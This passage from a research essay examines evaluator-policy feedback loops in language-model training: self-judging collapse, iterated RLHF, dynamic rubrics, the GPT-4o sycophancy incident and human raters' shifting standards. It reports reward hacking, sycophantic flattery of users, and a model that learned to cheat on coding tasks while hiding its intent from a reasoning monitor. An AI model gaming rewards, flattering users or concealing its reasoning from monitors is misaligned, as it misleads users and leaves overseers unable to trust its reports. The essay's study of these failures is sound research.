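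They also tested a fixed evaluator. The original model voted on every problem once, and they used the stored results as labels throughout. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best result with an updated vote. In this experiment, updating the evaluator caused the collapse and brought little benefit. When the stored labels differ between problems, the model can't score well by giving every problem the same answer. Stored labels wouldn't help with the 40% example, though, because the wrong answer could win the first vote and remain the label permanently.

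The damage a collapse does to other abilities may depend on the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a collapse under majority voting on mathematics, scores on programming and general knowledge were about the same as before, whereas training that rewarded the model's own certainty harmed performance on those tasks. Under majority voting, the model had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box, but most of its reasoning stayed orderly. That is milder than the near-random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, so majority voting doesn't always fail in the same way.

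### Where self-judging held up

Self-judging doesn't always lead to collapse. Yuan and colleagues' model and the Meta-Rewarding model were still improving when their experiments ended, though after only two and four rounds of self-judged training, respectively.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model directly on the test problems, without their answers. On a set of 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. Once all its attempts at a problem agree, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from them. With thousands of problems, the model keeps encountering new ones on which its attempts still disagree, and training keeps pushing it toward agreement.

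Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also avoided collapse, even after three passes through them. It worked about as well as training on the whole set with correct answers. The researchers could identify the easy problems without knowing any answers by choosing those on which the model's attempts agreed most. This probably works because the model is usually right when its attempts agree, though the method would also select problems on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

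### Remedies

Human data improved Yuan and colleagues' judge more than self-training did. The 1,630 judging examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added 3 points. Human-written data also weakens preference leakage. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and they found no threshold below which it clearly disappeared.

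Developers can use even a little outside information to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems and their correct answers, and with these they could stop training when performance was close to its peak. Performance on the other tests was also near its best at that point. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare new answers with earlier ones every 200 steps. That check is only as good as Claude 2's judgments, which may share the trained model's bias towards long answers.

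An outside judge can produce worse results than the model's own judgments. In the first round of the Meta-Rewarding experiment, replacing the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a separately trained reward model, lowered the win rate from 27.9% to 24.6%. The paper suggests that this happened because Starling favours longer answers. A judge from another model family may also be less independent than it looks if both models were trained on answers from the same teacher model.

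Correcting a biased judge's scores afterwards can reduce the bias. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against human comparisons of the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students more often than it wrongly favoured other models, by 17.8 points. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers slightly increased this gap, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

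Other methods let the evaluator change, but within limits. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Co-rewarding, which checks for agreement across related questions and takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. Like a target network, the slow copy delays the feedback without adding any outside information.

Developers can also train a separate verifier alongside the policy. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this. The verifier in RL Tango learns from whether the final answers are correct, a signal that comes from outside the loop. When no correct answers are available, CoVerRL's verifier learns from majority votes instead, so it may learn the majority's mistakes.

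## Reward models and rubrics updated as the policy changes

Many developers keep the evaluator separate from the policy and retrain it periodically so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same mistake. They change the criterion on purpose, to realign it with a goal outside the loop.

### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from answers the policy gave before training began. If most of those were short, it may have learned that longer is better without any examples of answers that were too long. Its score then keeps rising as training leads the policy to pad its answers.

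In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the latest policy's answers and then train the policy again. Companies already did this, but it was unclear whether repetition removed overoptimisation, postponed it, or led to a cycle in which the policy kept finding new flaws in the reward model.

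### Four rounds with a simulated gold standard

The policy in their experiments was Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied all the preference labels. In each round, the gold model compared two of the policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a proxy on these comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very small penalty for divergence. They ran four rounds, repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds, and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 unseen instructions.

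They varied what each round carried over from earlier ones:

- **Preference data.** The new reward model learned from the latest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of all of them that was the size of one round's set.
- **Reward models.** The policy trained against the latest reward model or a combination of all of them. The combinations were the average of their scores, the lowest of their scores, and a single model with the average of their weights.
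- **Starting policy.** Each round began from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a blend of the weights with which the previous round had begun and ended.

Overoptimisation fell over the four rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's divergence from the original passed about 200. When every round restarted from the original policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, regardless of how the researchers combined the preference data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

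Pooling all the comparisons worked best. Using only the latest ones also did much better than the first round. Both of those reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons, so fresh data helped even without more of it. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest data, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having more comparisons, which totaled 4,000 by the fourth round.

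Combining reward models made little difference when they had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched the result from pooled data by the fourth round.

The choice of starting policy mattered more, and restarting from the original was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the weights gave steady improvement but couldn't recover the worst runs. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already exploited a bad one. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy in the policy's answers, which had become less varied and so left fewer alternatives for training to reinforce.

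Some overoptimisation remained in every set-up. Average scores partly hid it, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions separated again once the policy had moved far from the original. The mismatch matters most among the highest-scoring answers, because training pushes the policy towards them.

### Corrections that overshoot

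Retraining can go wrong even if every label is correct. Suppose people like 400-word answers best, and the reward model can learn only how much extra length helps. It estimates this as 400 minus the average length in its data. Each round restarts from a policy that writes 200-word answers, and training then changes that length by 1.2 times the estimate.

In the first round the estimate is 200, so answers grow to 440 words. If the next reward model is trained only on those answers, its estimate is −40, and answers shrink to 152 words by the end of the second round.

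| Round | Length, latest comparisons only | Length, all comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 440 | 440 |
| 2 | 152 | 296 |
| 3 | 498 | 306 |
| 4 | 83 | 308 |

With only the latest data, the swings grow because the policy overshoots in response to each correction. Each change in the criterion opposes the last change in the trait, so this isn't runaway in Fisher's sense. Pooling the data damps the swings, as would having the policy move less than one word for each unit of the estimate.

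Wolf and colleagues relate iterated RLHF to a theory of models whose use changes the data they later learn from. The theory guarantees that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They note that RLHF generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. Their experiments did not show swings like those in the table, but the theory doesn't rule them out.

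The pooled version settles near 309 words, short of the ideal 400, because every round restarts from 200. In this arithmetic, continuing from the latest policy would soon bring the length close to 400, but in the experiments it worked worst, because real policies carry over more than their average length. Wolf and colleagues accept that restarting limits how much a policy can gain from further training.

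### The same labeller every round

The gold model never changed, so the new labels always reflected the same standard, however much the policy changed. Human raters disagree with one another and get tired, and their standards may shift as they read more of the policy's answers.

The gold model also has flaws, because it is a trained approximation of human preferences. The proxies could learn these flaws from its labels, and an answer that exploited them would count as a real improvement. The experiment is good evidence that repeated correction helps when the labels come from a consistent outside standard, but it cannot show how well correction works when that standard changes.

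The same limitation applies to some work on robots and other agents. Zong and colleagues describe several systems that update a reward model while the agent learns. A scripted teacher compares pairs of the agent's attempts at a task to provide the data for these updates, so the target again stays fixed.

### Scoring with rubrics

Some developers replace the reward model's single score with a rubric of separate criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

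$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the score that a judge gives the answer on it. For the business letter, one criterion might be whether the draft states the order number, and another whether it asks for a reply by a certain date. A developer can read the rubric and see why one draft beat another, which is hard to do with a reward model.

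A fixed rubric can also go stale, even if nobody exploits it. Once every draft states the order number, that criterion no longer separates good drafts from bad ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and WeChat, shows why this stops training. If the policy shifts a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from answer B to answer A, its expected score changes by

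$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(E(A) - E(B)\bigr)$$

where $E$ is the evaluator's score. When all the answers score the same, no shift improves the expected score, and training has nothing to follow.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence. Before training, the model wrote criteria such as using the right formula and showing the steps. Two answers met all of them and tied, although one used an implausibly fast rotation. After training, the model wrote criteria about how an answer estimated the storm's size and speed, and the better answer scored 53 points to the other's 24.

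### How DynamicRubric works

DynamicRubric uses three language models, which can all start as copies of the same one. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. The generator reads them and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The verifier checks every answer against every criterion, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7.

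Training alternates between the generator and the policy. First the researchers hold the policy fixed and train the generator on the policy's current answers. Then they hold the generator fixed and train the policy on the resulting scores. The verifier stays frozen throughout.

The generator earns one of its two rewards for criteria that separate the current answers. If a fraction $\bar v$ of the answers meet a criterion, the reward is $\bar v(1-\bar v)$. With eight answers, the reward is 0.25 if four meet the criterion, about 0.11 if only one does, and zero if all do.

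This reward doesn't depend on which answers are better. Reversing every yes and no would leave it unchanged but would make the worst answers score highest. The second reward therefore uses Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's answers, and the verifier applies them to the ranked answers. The generator's reward increases as the resulting scores get closer to Nectar's ranking.

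These rankings give the criterion a fixed reference because they don't depend on the policy's current outputs. GPT-4 produced them, so they are not human judgments.

### What updating the rubric achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B against several evaluators. The first two columns of the table give win rates and the last two give benchmark scores, all judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Evaluator during training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
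|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone, 235B | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8B | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric also came first on all four benchmarks when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The policies improved too on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, whose answers a program can check. This makes it less likely that training merely taught them a style that judge models score highly.

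Nemotron matched recorded preferences more often than the trained generator on several tests, including RM-Bench, where it was right 85.2% of the time, against 69.8% for the generator. Yet the policy trained against Nemotron did worse than the untrained model on two of the four benchmarks. The policy may have found flaws in Nemotron that those tests miss, or Nemotron may have been poor at separating this policy's answers. In either case, accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a bad predictor of how well the evaluator would train a policy.

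These comparisons mix the effect of updating the evaluator with the effect of letting it see the answers before it writes the criteria. A separate experiment tested updating more directly. After one round of training both models, the researchers trained the generator further on answers from either the original policy or the new one. The new policy's answers improved the generator more, and further training on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. The researchers then trained the new policy further with either the old generator or the one updated on the new policy's answers. Training with the updated generator improved all four benchmark scores, and training with the old one produced smaller gains.

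The updated generator had also received more training than the old one, which could explain part of its advantage. Since extra training on old answers didn't reliably help, the fresh answers probably contributed too. But the experiment covered only two rounds, too few to reveal a slow drift in the criterion.

The researchers also removed each of the generator's two rewards in turn and measured average accuracy over six sets of recorded preferences. Accuracy was 58.1% with both rewards, 52.7% without the one for separating answers, and 56.9% without the ranked anchor.

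Outside grounding may matter more than this result suggests. The generator started as a language model that already encoded a good deal about what makes an answer good, and its instructions called for criteria for which "yes" meant good. The test also covered only one stage of generator training, on answers from one fixed policy. A small error in direction therefore could not change the policy and reappear in the next set of answers, as it could over many rounds of a loop.

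WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer search queries. In a test on live traffic, it significantly increased the number of searches, the time people spent and their positive responses, although the paper gives no figures. The test is useful evidence from outside the training loop, but it compared the model with the previous production model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from updating the evaluator. People may also spend longer on a search service for reasons other than better answers.

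### When the wording stays the same

Shan and Shao describe a way for a rubric to change without anyone editing it. In semantic drift, the meaning of a criterion shifts during training while its words stay the same. They suggest three causes:

- The policy's answers change. "Factual accuracy" separates true answers from false ones when the policy is often wrong, but it picks out small slips when the policy is nearly always right.
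- The policy learns to meet the letter of a criterion without its purpose, for example by writing that it has ensured safety.
- The judge that applies the criterion changes, because developers retrain it on new answers.

Only the third case changes the score a given answer would get. In the other two, the evaluator may stay fixed while the policy moves to answers for which the criterion is less useful or easier to game.

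To measure drift, Shan and Shao propose keeping a set of reference answers and scoring them again during training. For criterion $c_k$ at step $t$,

$$\text{Drift}(c_k,t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_t$ and $s_0$ are the current and original scores of the same answers. If the judge ranks five reference answers as before except that the top two have changed places, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the drift is 0.1.

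This is a more exact form of the rescoring check suggested for the letter-writer. It can detect the third cause but not the first two, because a frozen judge gives the reference answers the same scores however the policy behaves. It also misses a judge that starts raising every score by the same amount, since the correlation stays at 1. The check shows drift whether the judge has improved or deteriorated. Shan and Shao suggest also using human annotations or a fixed, stronger judge, which could help distinguish improvement from deterioration.

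The evidence for semantic drift is limited. Shan and Shao call it their own synthesis of the literature and say that nobody has yet validated the measure. Their main example is EvoLM, a system whose rubric went from requiring mathematical accuracy to specifying 144 as the answer. Because the rubric's wording changed, this isn't semantic drift as they define it. DynamicRubric also changes the wording, and its frozen verifier keeps applying any given criterion in the same way.

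### Whether judge and policy settle on shared shortcuts

Wang and colleagues favour updating evaluators, despite their warning that without outside grounding an evaluator and policy can settle on shared shortcuts.

The iterated RLHF and DynamicRubric experiments directly support updating the evaluator. Both compared a stale evaluator with an updated one, and the updated one trained better policies each time. But both also had a fixed outside standard, so neither contradicts the warning.

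Wang and colleagues give weaker support for the warning. They cite a system called URPO, in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. That is a reason to keep the human data, but it doesn't show that a good evaluator gets worse by adapting to a policy.

They also write that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots, and cite two papers. One is the study by Wolf and colleagues, in which the reward models' blind spots shrank. In the other, by Bowen Baker and others, a monitor read a model's reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When training also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning. This is a serious failure, but only the policy had adapted, so the policy exploited the evaluator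 rather than converging with it.

The models that trained on their own majority votes provide better evidence for the warning. They collapsed when the votes were updated, and using stored labels prevented the collapse. The evaluator in that experiment got all its information from the policy. Most real systems fall between that and a fixed gold standard. Repeating the four-round experiment with a growing share of labels from the previous round's reward model could show how much outside labelling the correction needs in such systems.

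Wang and colleagues recommend either outside preference data or a contest between the reward model and the policy. In a method called APO, the two train against each other, and the reward model learns not to overrate the policy's latest answers without needing new human labels at every step. This may expose flaws faster than ordinary retraining, but finding an answer that the reward model scores too highly still requires some standard for the correct score.

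For DynamicRubric, that standard is the set of ranked answers. In WeChat's production system, developers periodically replace these answers to keep training in line with changing objectives. This keeps the standard up to date but also allows it to shift, and whoever ranks the new answers may by then be used to the system's style.

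## People whose standards shift as they rate AI assistants

Someone who has used an AI assistant every day for a year may rate its answers differently from someone who has never tried one. If the assistant's developer trains the next version on her ratings, any change in her standards affects that version.

A feedback loop forms only if ratings change the assistant and the assistant changes the people who rate it. OpenAI described the first effect in some detail in 2025, after an update to ChatGPT went wrong. Evidence for the second comes mostly from psychology experiments.

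### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

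A small change in weighting can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and three points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall, and training discourages it. At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages it.

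OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched the model.

The user test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added to the training reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, regardless of how else its answers have changed. The expert testers were a more independent check.

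OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

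OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but not with users who come to expect it, because they would still be satisfied months later.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives the weights of the signals or the effect of removing each change separately. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports whether users' standards changed, and the episode could have happened without such a change. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident says sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable", which describes a model adapting to evaluators whose standards stay fixed.

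### How flattery affects the people who receive it

Later research found the same tendency in many other models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

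Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how such answers affect the person asking. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives regression estimates of how much endorsement, compared with criticism, changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

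| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who read endorsement also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

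A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered the first and third experiments. The published version added the second. In it, people rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much as when they thought it came from a human, so being wary of AI advice doesn't seem to protect people from it.

The experiments did not include a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

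These results support OpenAI's suggestion that users reward agreeable answers. But each person rated only the reply they had just received, so the experiments don't show whether flattery makes people like flattery more. To find out, researchers could have both groups rate the same new set of answers a week later. The flattered group would plausibly rate frank answers lower, since they are more convinced that they were right.

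A faster loop might operate within a single conversation. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other over a long exchange until harmful beliefs take hold. This could happen without retraining, because the chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written. Their paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it experimentally.

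### Learning a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides better evidence that people's own judgments shift. Fifty people saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

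Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When they trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards sad, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as more sad. When the faces don't help predict the label, always guessing the more common label is the most accurate strategy.

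RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the model. If people prefer the more polished of two answers 53% of the time, a reward model can correctly represent this as a difference of 0.12 points. But with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, a policy that initially produced both kinds equally often would end up producing the polished kind 77% of the time.

In the next stage, 50 new people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in which they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot found that the share of "more sad" among people's initial answers, given before they saw the network's, rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it in their own initial answers.

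Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw either kind under a false label.

| Source of the answers | Label | First answers "more sad", first block | Last block | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | No significant change | No significant change | 11.3% |

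Both the answers and their label affected how often people gave way to them. Calling human answers "AI" nearly tripled the rate, perhaps because people assumed a machine would be better at the task.

The bias grew from about 3 points in the first group to about 11 points in the last block of the third. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the third group's answers, so there is little reason to assume that a second round would multiply the bias by the same amount. If it did, people would answer "more sad" more than 90% of the time. People also lost most of their initial bias with practice when they worked alone, and a similar effect might limit the bias over a longer period.

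### When the machine is right

In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 points on average, and one was noisy but unbiased. The participants again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

After 30 trials with each algorithm, the biased one had raised people's estimates by about 2 points over those they made alone. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their estimates averaged about 5 points too high and were still rising. They had moved about a fifth of the way towards the algorithm's estimates. That fraction is roughly what Wei and colleagues call $\beta$, although their model applies it to what people like, whereas these participants were estimating a fact.

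The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and by about 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. The correct and biased algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the correct one had influenced them more. Asking raters whether an assistant has changed their standards is therefore unlikely to reveal the harmful changes.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers tested people soon after exposure and say it is still unknown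 how long such effects last.

Exposure to AI suggestions can also weaken a bias that people already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women with simulated AI help. Their choices became more stereotyped when the help reinforced gender stereotypes, and the bias reversed when the help challenged them. The study compared choices made with and without the help, so participants may have been following the suggestions more than learning from them.

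### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants can influence people's opinions as they type. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as those without AI help to agree with the assistant's position in their paragraph, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

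Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. After writing with biased autocomplete suggestions on topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, people reported attitudes closer to the assistant's position.

Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task made no difference.

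The letter-writer's loop requires people's standards for judging text to change, but these experiments measured only their opinions about a topic. Someone could come to oppose the death penalty after using the assistant and still think it writes badly.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues observed people's standards for AI output changing in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied nine practitioners who had built software on language models, watching them write automatic tests for a model's answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which had picked out well-known people and things in 100 tweets and written a sentence about each. The practitioners graded some of these answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a tool called EvalGen looked for tests that matched their grades.

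The more answers people graded, the more their criteria changed. They added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones, and several went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. One practitioner who graded before choosing criteria found rules they couldn't have gotten from the instructions alone. Another, who chose criteria first, thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

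Graders' standards can shift when a new case makes a rule unclear. The instructions told the model not to treat hashtags as names, but a tweet might mention a famous singer only in a hashtag. Someone grading that answer has to decide what the rule was for, and may then want to regrade the previous ten answers.

Much of what is called criteria drift is learning, and a developer who suppressed it would lose useful information. Holding people to the criteria they wrote before seeing any answers would be like holding Charlie to the preferences he had before therapy. But standards could also slip during the same session. If every description in the first 50 answers is bland, a grader may stop marking blandness down because she has forgotten that a description could be better.

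The study can't separate the two, and it wasn't designed to. It had only nine participants, who each used the tool for up to 40 minutes, and the model they graded never changed.

### Telling drift from learning

The letter-writer's rescoring check works here too. If her new ratings of old letters predict replies better than her first ratings did, she has probably learned something, provided she doesn't know which letters got replies. The dots experiment worked similarly, because the true percentage was known.

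Often no such outcome exists, or it takes years to appear. In those cases, researchers could randomly assign each rater to one of two assistants with opposite styles and compare how the two groups' standards change. Learning about the task should shift both groups' standards in the same direction, while getting used to an assistant should shift each group's standards towards that assistant's style.

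Suppose everyone starts out rating polished letters 0.5 points above plain ones. After a month, people with a polished assistant put the gap at 0.7, and people with a plain assistant put it at −0.3. Their ratings have changed by $\Delta_1 = 0.2$ and $\Delta_2 = -0.8$, which can be split into

$$\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2} = -0.3 \qquad\qquad \frac{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}{2} = 0.5$$

Both groups have come to value polish 0.3 points less, perhaps because they noticed that it hides missing details. Each group has also moved 0.5 points towards the style of its own assistant. Someone who looked only at the first group would see an increase of 0.2 points and miss both effects.

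This split assumes that both assistants shift their users' standards equally. It could also mistake learning for drift, because people whose assistant often leaves out the order number learn to check for it, while people with a more careful assistant don't. To test for this, researchers could show each group the other's examples and explain what to look for. If the groups then agree, one of them probably just hadn't learned what the other had, but if each still prefers its own assistant's style, drift is more likely. The shift that both groups share may not be learning either, since two assistants can have the same bad habit, so a third group should rate only letters that people wrote.

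### An experiment that would close the loop

None of these studies retrained a system on the judgments of people whom the system had already changed. Glickman and Sharot came closest. They trained a network on people's judgments and had new people interact with it, but they didn't retrain the network on the new people's judgments. Cheng and colleagues and the writing-assistant researchers set their systems' behaviour in advance. Wei and colleagues studied a loop that does continue, but they modelled its users with equations. Companies that train on feedback from regular users may already be running the whole loop, although OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't report any measurement of how its users changed.

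An experiment could use an assistant that drafts business letters, with one round of rating and retraining a week. It would need three groups:

| Group | Raters | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The same people every week | Retrained weekly on their ratings |
| Fresh raters | New people every week | Retrained weekly on their ratings |
| Frozen assistant | The same people every week | Never retrained |

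Every week, all the raters would also score the same set of old letters, unmarked among the new ones, to show whether their standards had shifted. Other participants would play the suppliers and decide whether to answer the letters, which would give the researchers an outcome from outside the feedback loop.

If the drafts became more polished in the full loop than with fresh raters, the change in the raters must have contributed. If the full-loop raters also changed their scores for the old letters more than raters with a frozen assistant did, retraining the assistant must have contributed to the change in the raters. Together, these results would show that the raters and the assistant change each other, but not that the feedback is runaway.

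That would depend on whether each week added more extra polish than the week before. Suppose the full loop adds one extra unit of polish in the first week. If each later week adds 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 4.1 units after five weeks and 6.5 after ten, and it will never exceed 10. If each later week adds 1.1 times as much, the totals are 6.1 and 15.9, and they keep growing without limit. With noisy ratings, a five-week experiment could easily miss the difference.

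Fresh raters would also be hard to find. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so most recruits would already be used to some assistant's style, which would make the first two groups look more alike than they should. The researchers could avoid this by studying a habit that no popular assistant has, such as ending every letter with a proverb, as long as a few people liked it at the start.

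## What makes the loop run away or settle

In each of the eight cases, an evaluator selects a trait. The cases differ in how strongly the selected trait changes what the evaluator favours next, and in what limits change in the trait or in the evaluator's preferences.

| Case | Evaluator | Trait | Coupling | Anchors | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock tails | Peahens | Tail length | Offspring inherit tail and preference genes together | Predation, cost of choosing | Stable point, cycles or runaway, depending on coupling | Proof and simulation; experiments on half the loop |
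| Proxy goals in trained systems | Training loss or reward | Goal the network learns | None shown | Developer sets the loss | Exploitation of a fixed evaluator | Simulation with a contrived function |
| Learned value estimates | Critic | Actor's behaviour | Critic learns from its own ratings, actor follows them | Real reward | Large errors, mostly temporary | Proof and experiment |
| Recommender systems | User | Mix of items in the feed | Exposure changes interests, clicks change the feed | Boredom, friends, other sources | Drift in models, small or no effects measured in people | Proof and simulation; experiments on half the loop |
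| Retrained generative models | Users who pick outputs | What the model produces | Taste follows output, picks become training data | Real reference data | One kind takes over, or a stable mixture | Proof; experiments with simulated users |
| Self-judging language models | The model itself | Its answers | Shared weights, majority votes | Human examples, known answers | Gains, sometimes followed by collapse | Proof and experiment |
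| Updated reward models and rubrics | Separate model or rubric | Policy's answers | Retraining on those answers | Outside labels or rankings | Less overoptimisation | Experiment |
| People rating AI assistants | Human raters | Assistant's style | Raters adapt, ratings train the assistant | Practice, real outcomes | Judgments shift, full loop untested | Experiments on half the loop; observation |

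The clearest cases of runaway feedback in working networks are the critic that trained its own actor and the model that learned from its own majority votes. In both, much of the evaluator's information came from its own earlier output or the policy's. The reward models that received outside labels in every round improved instead.

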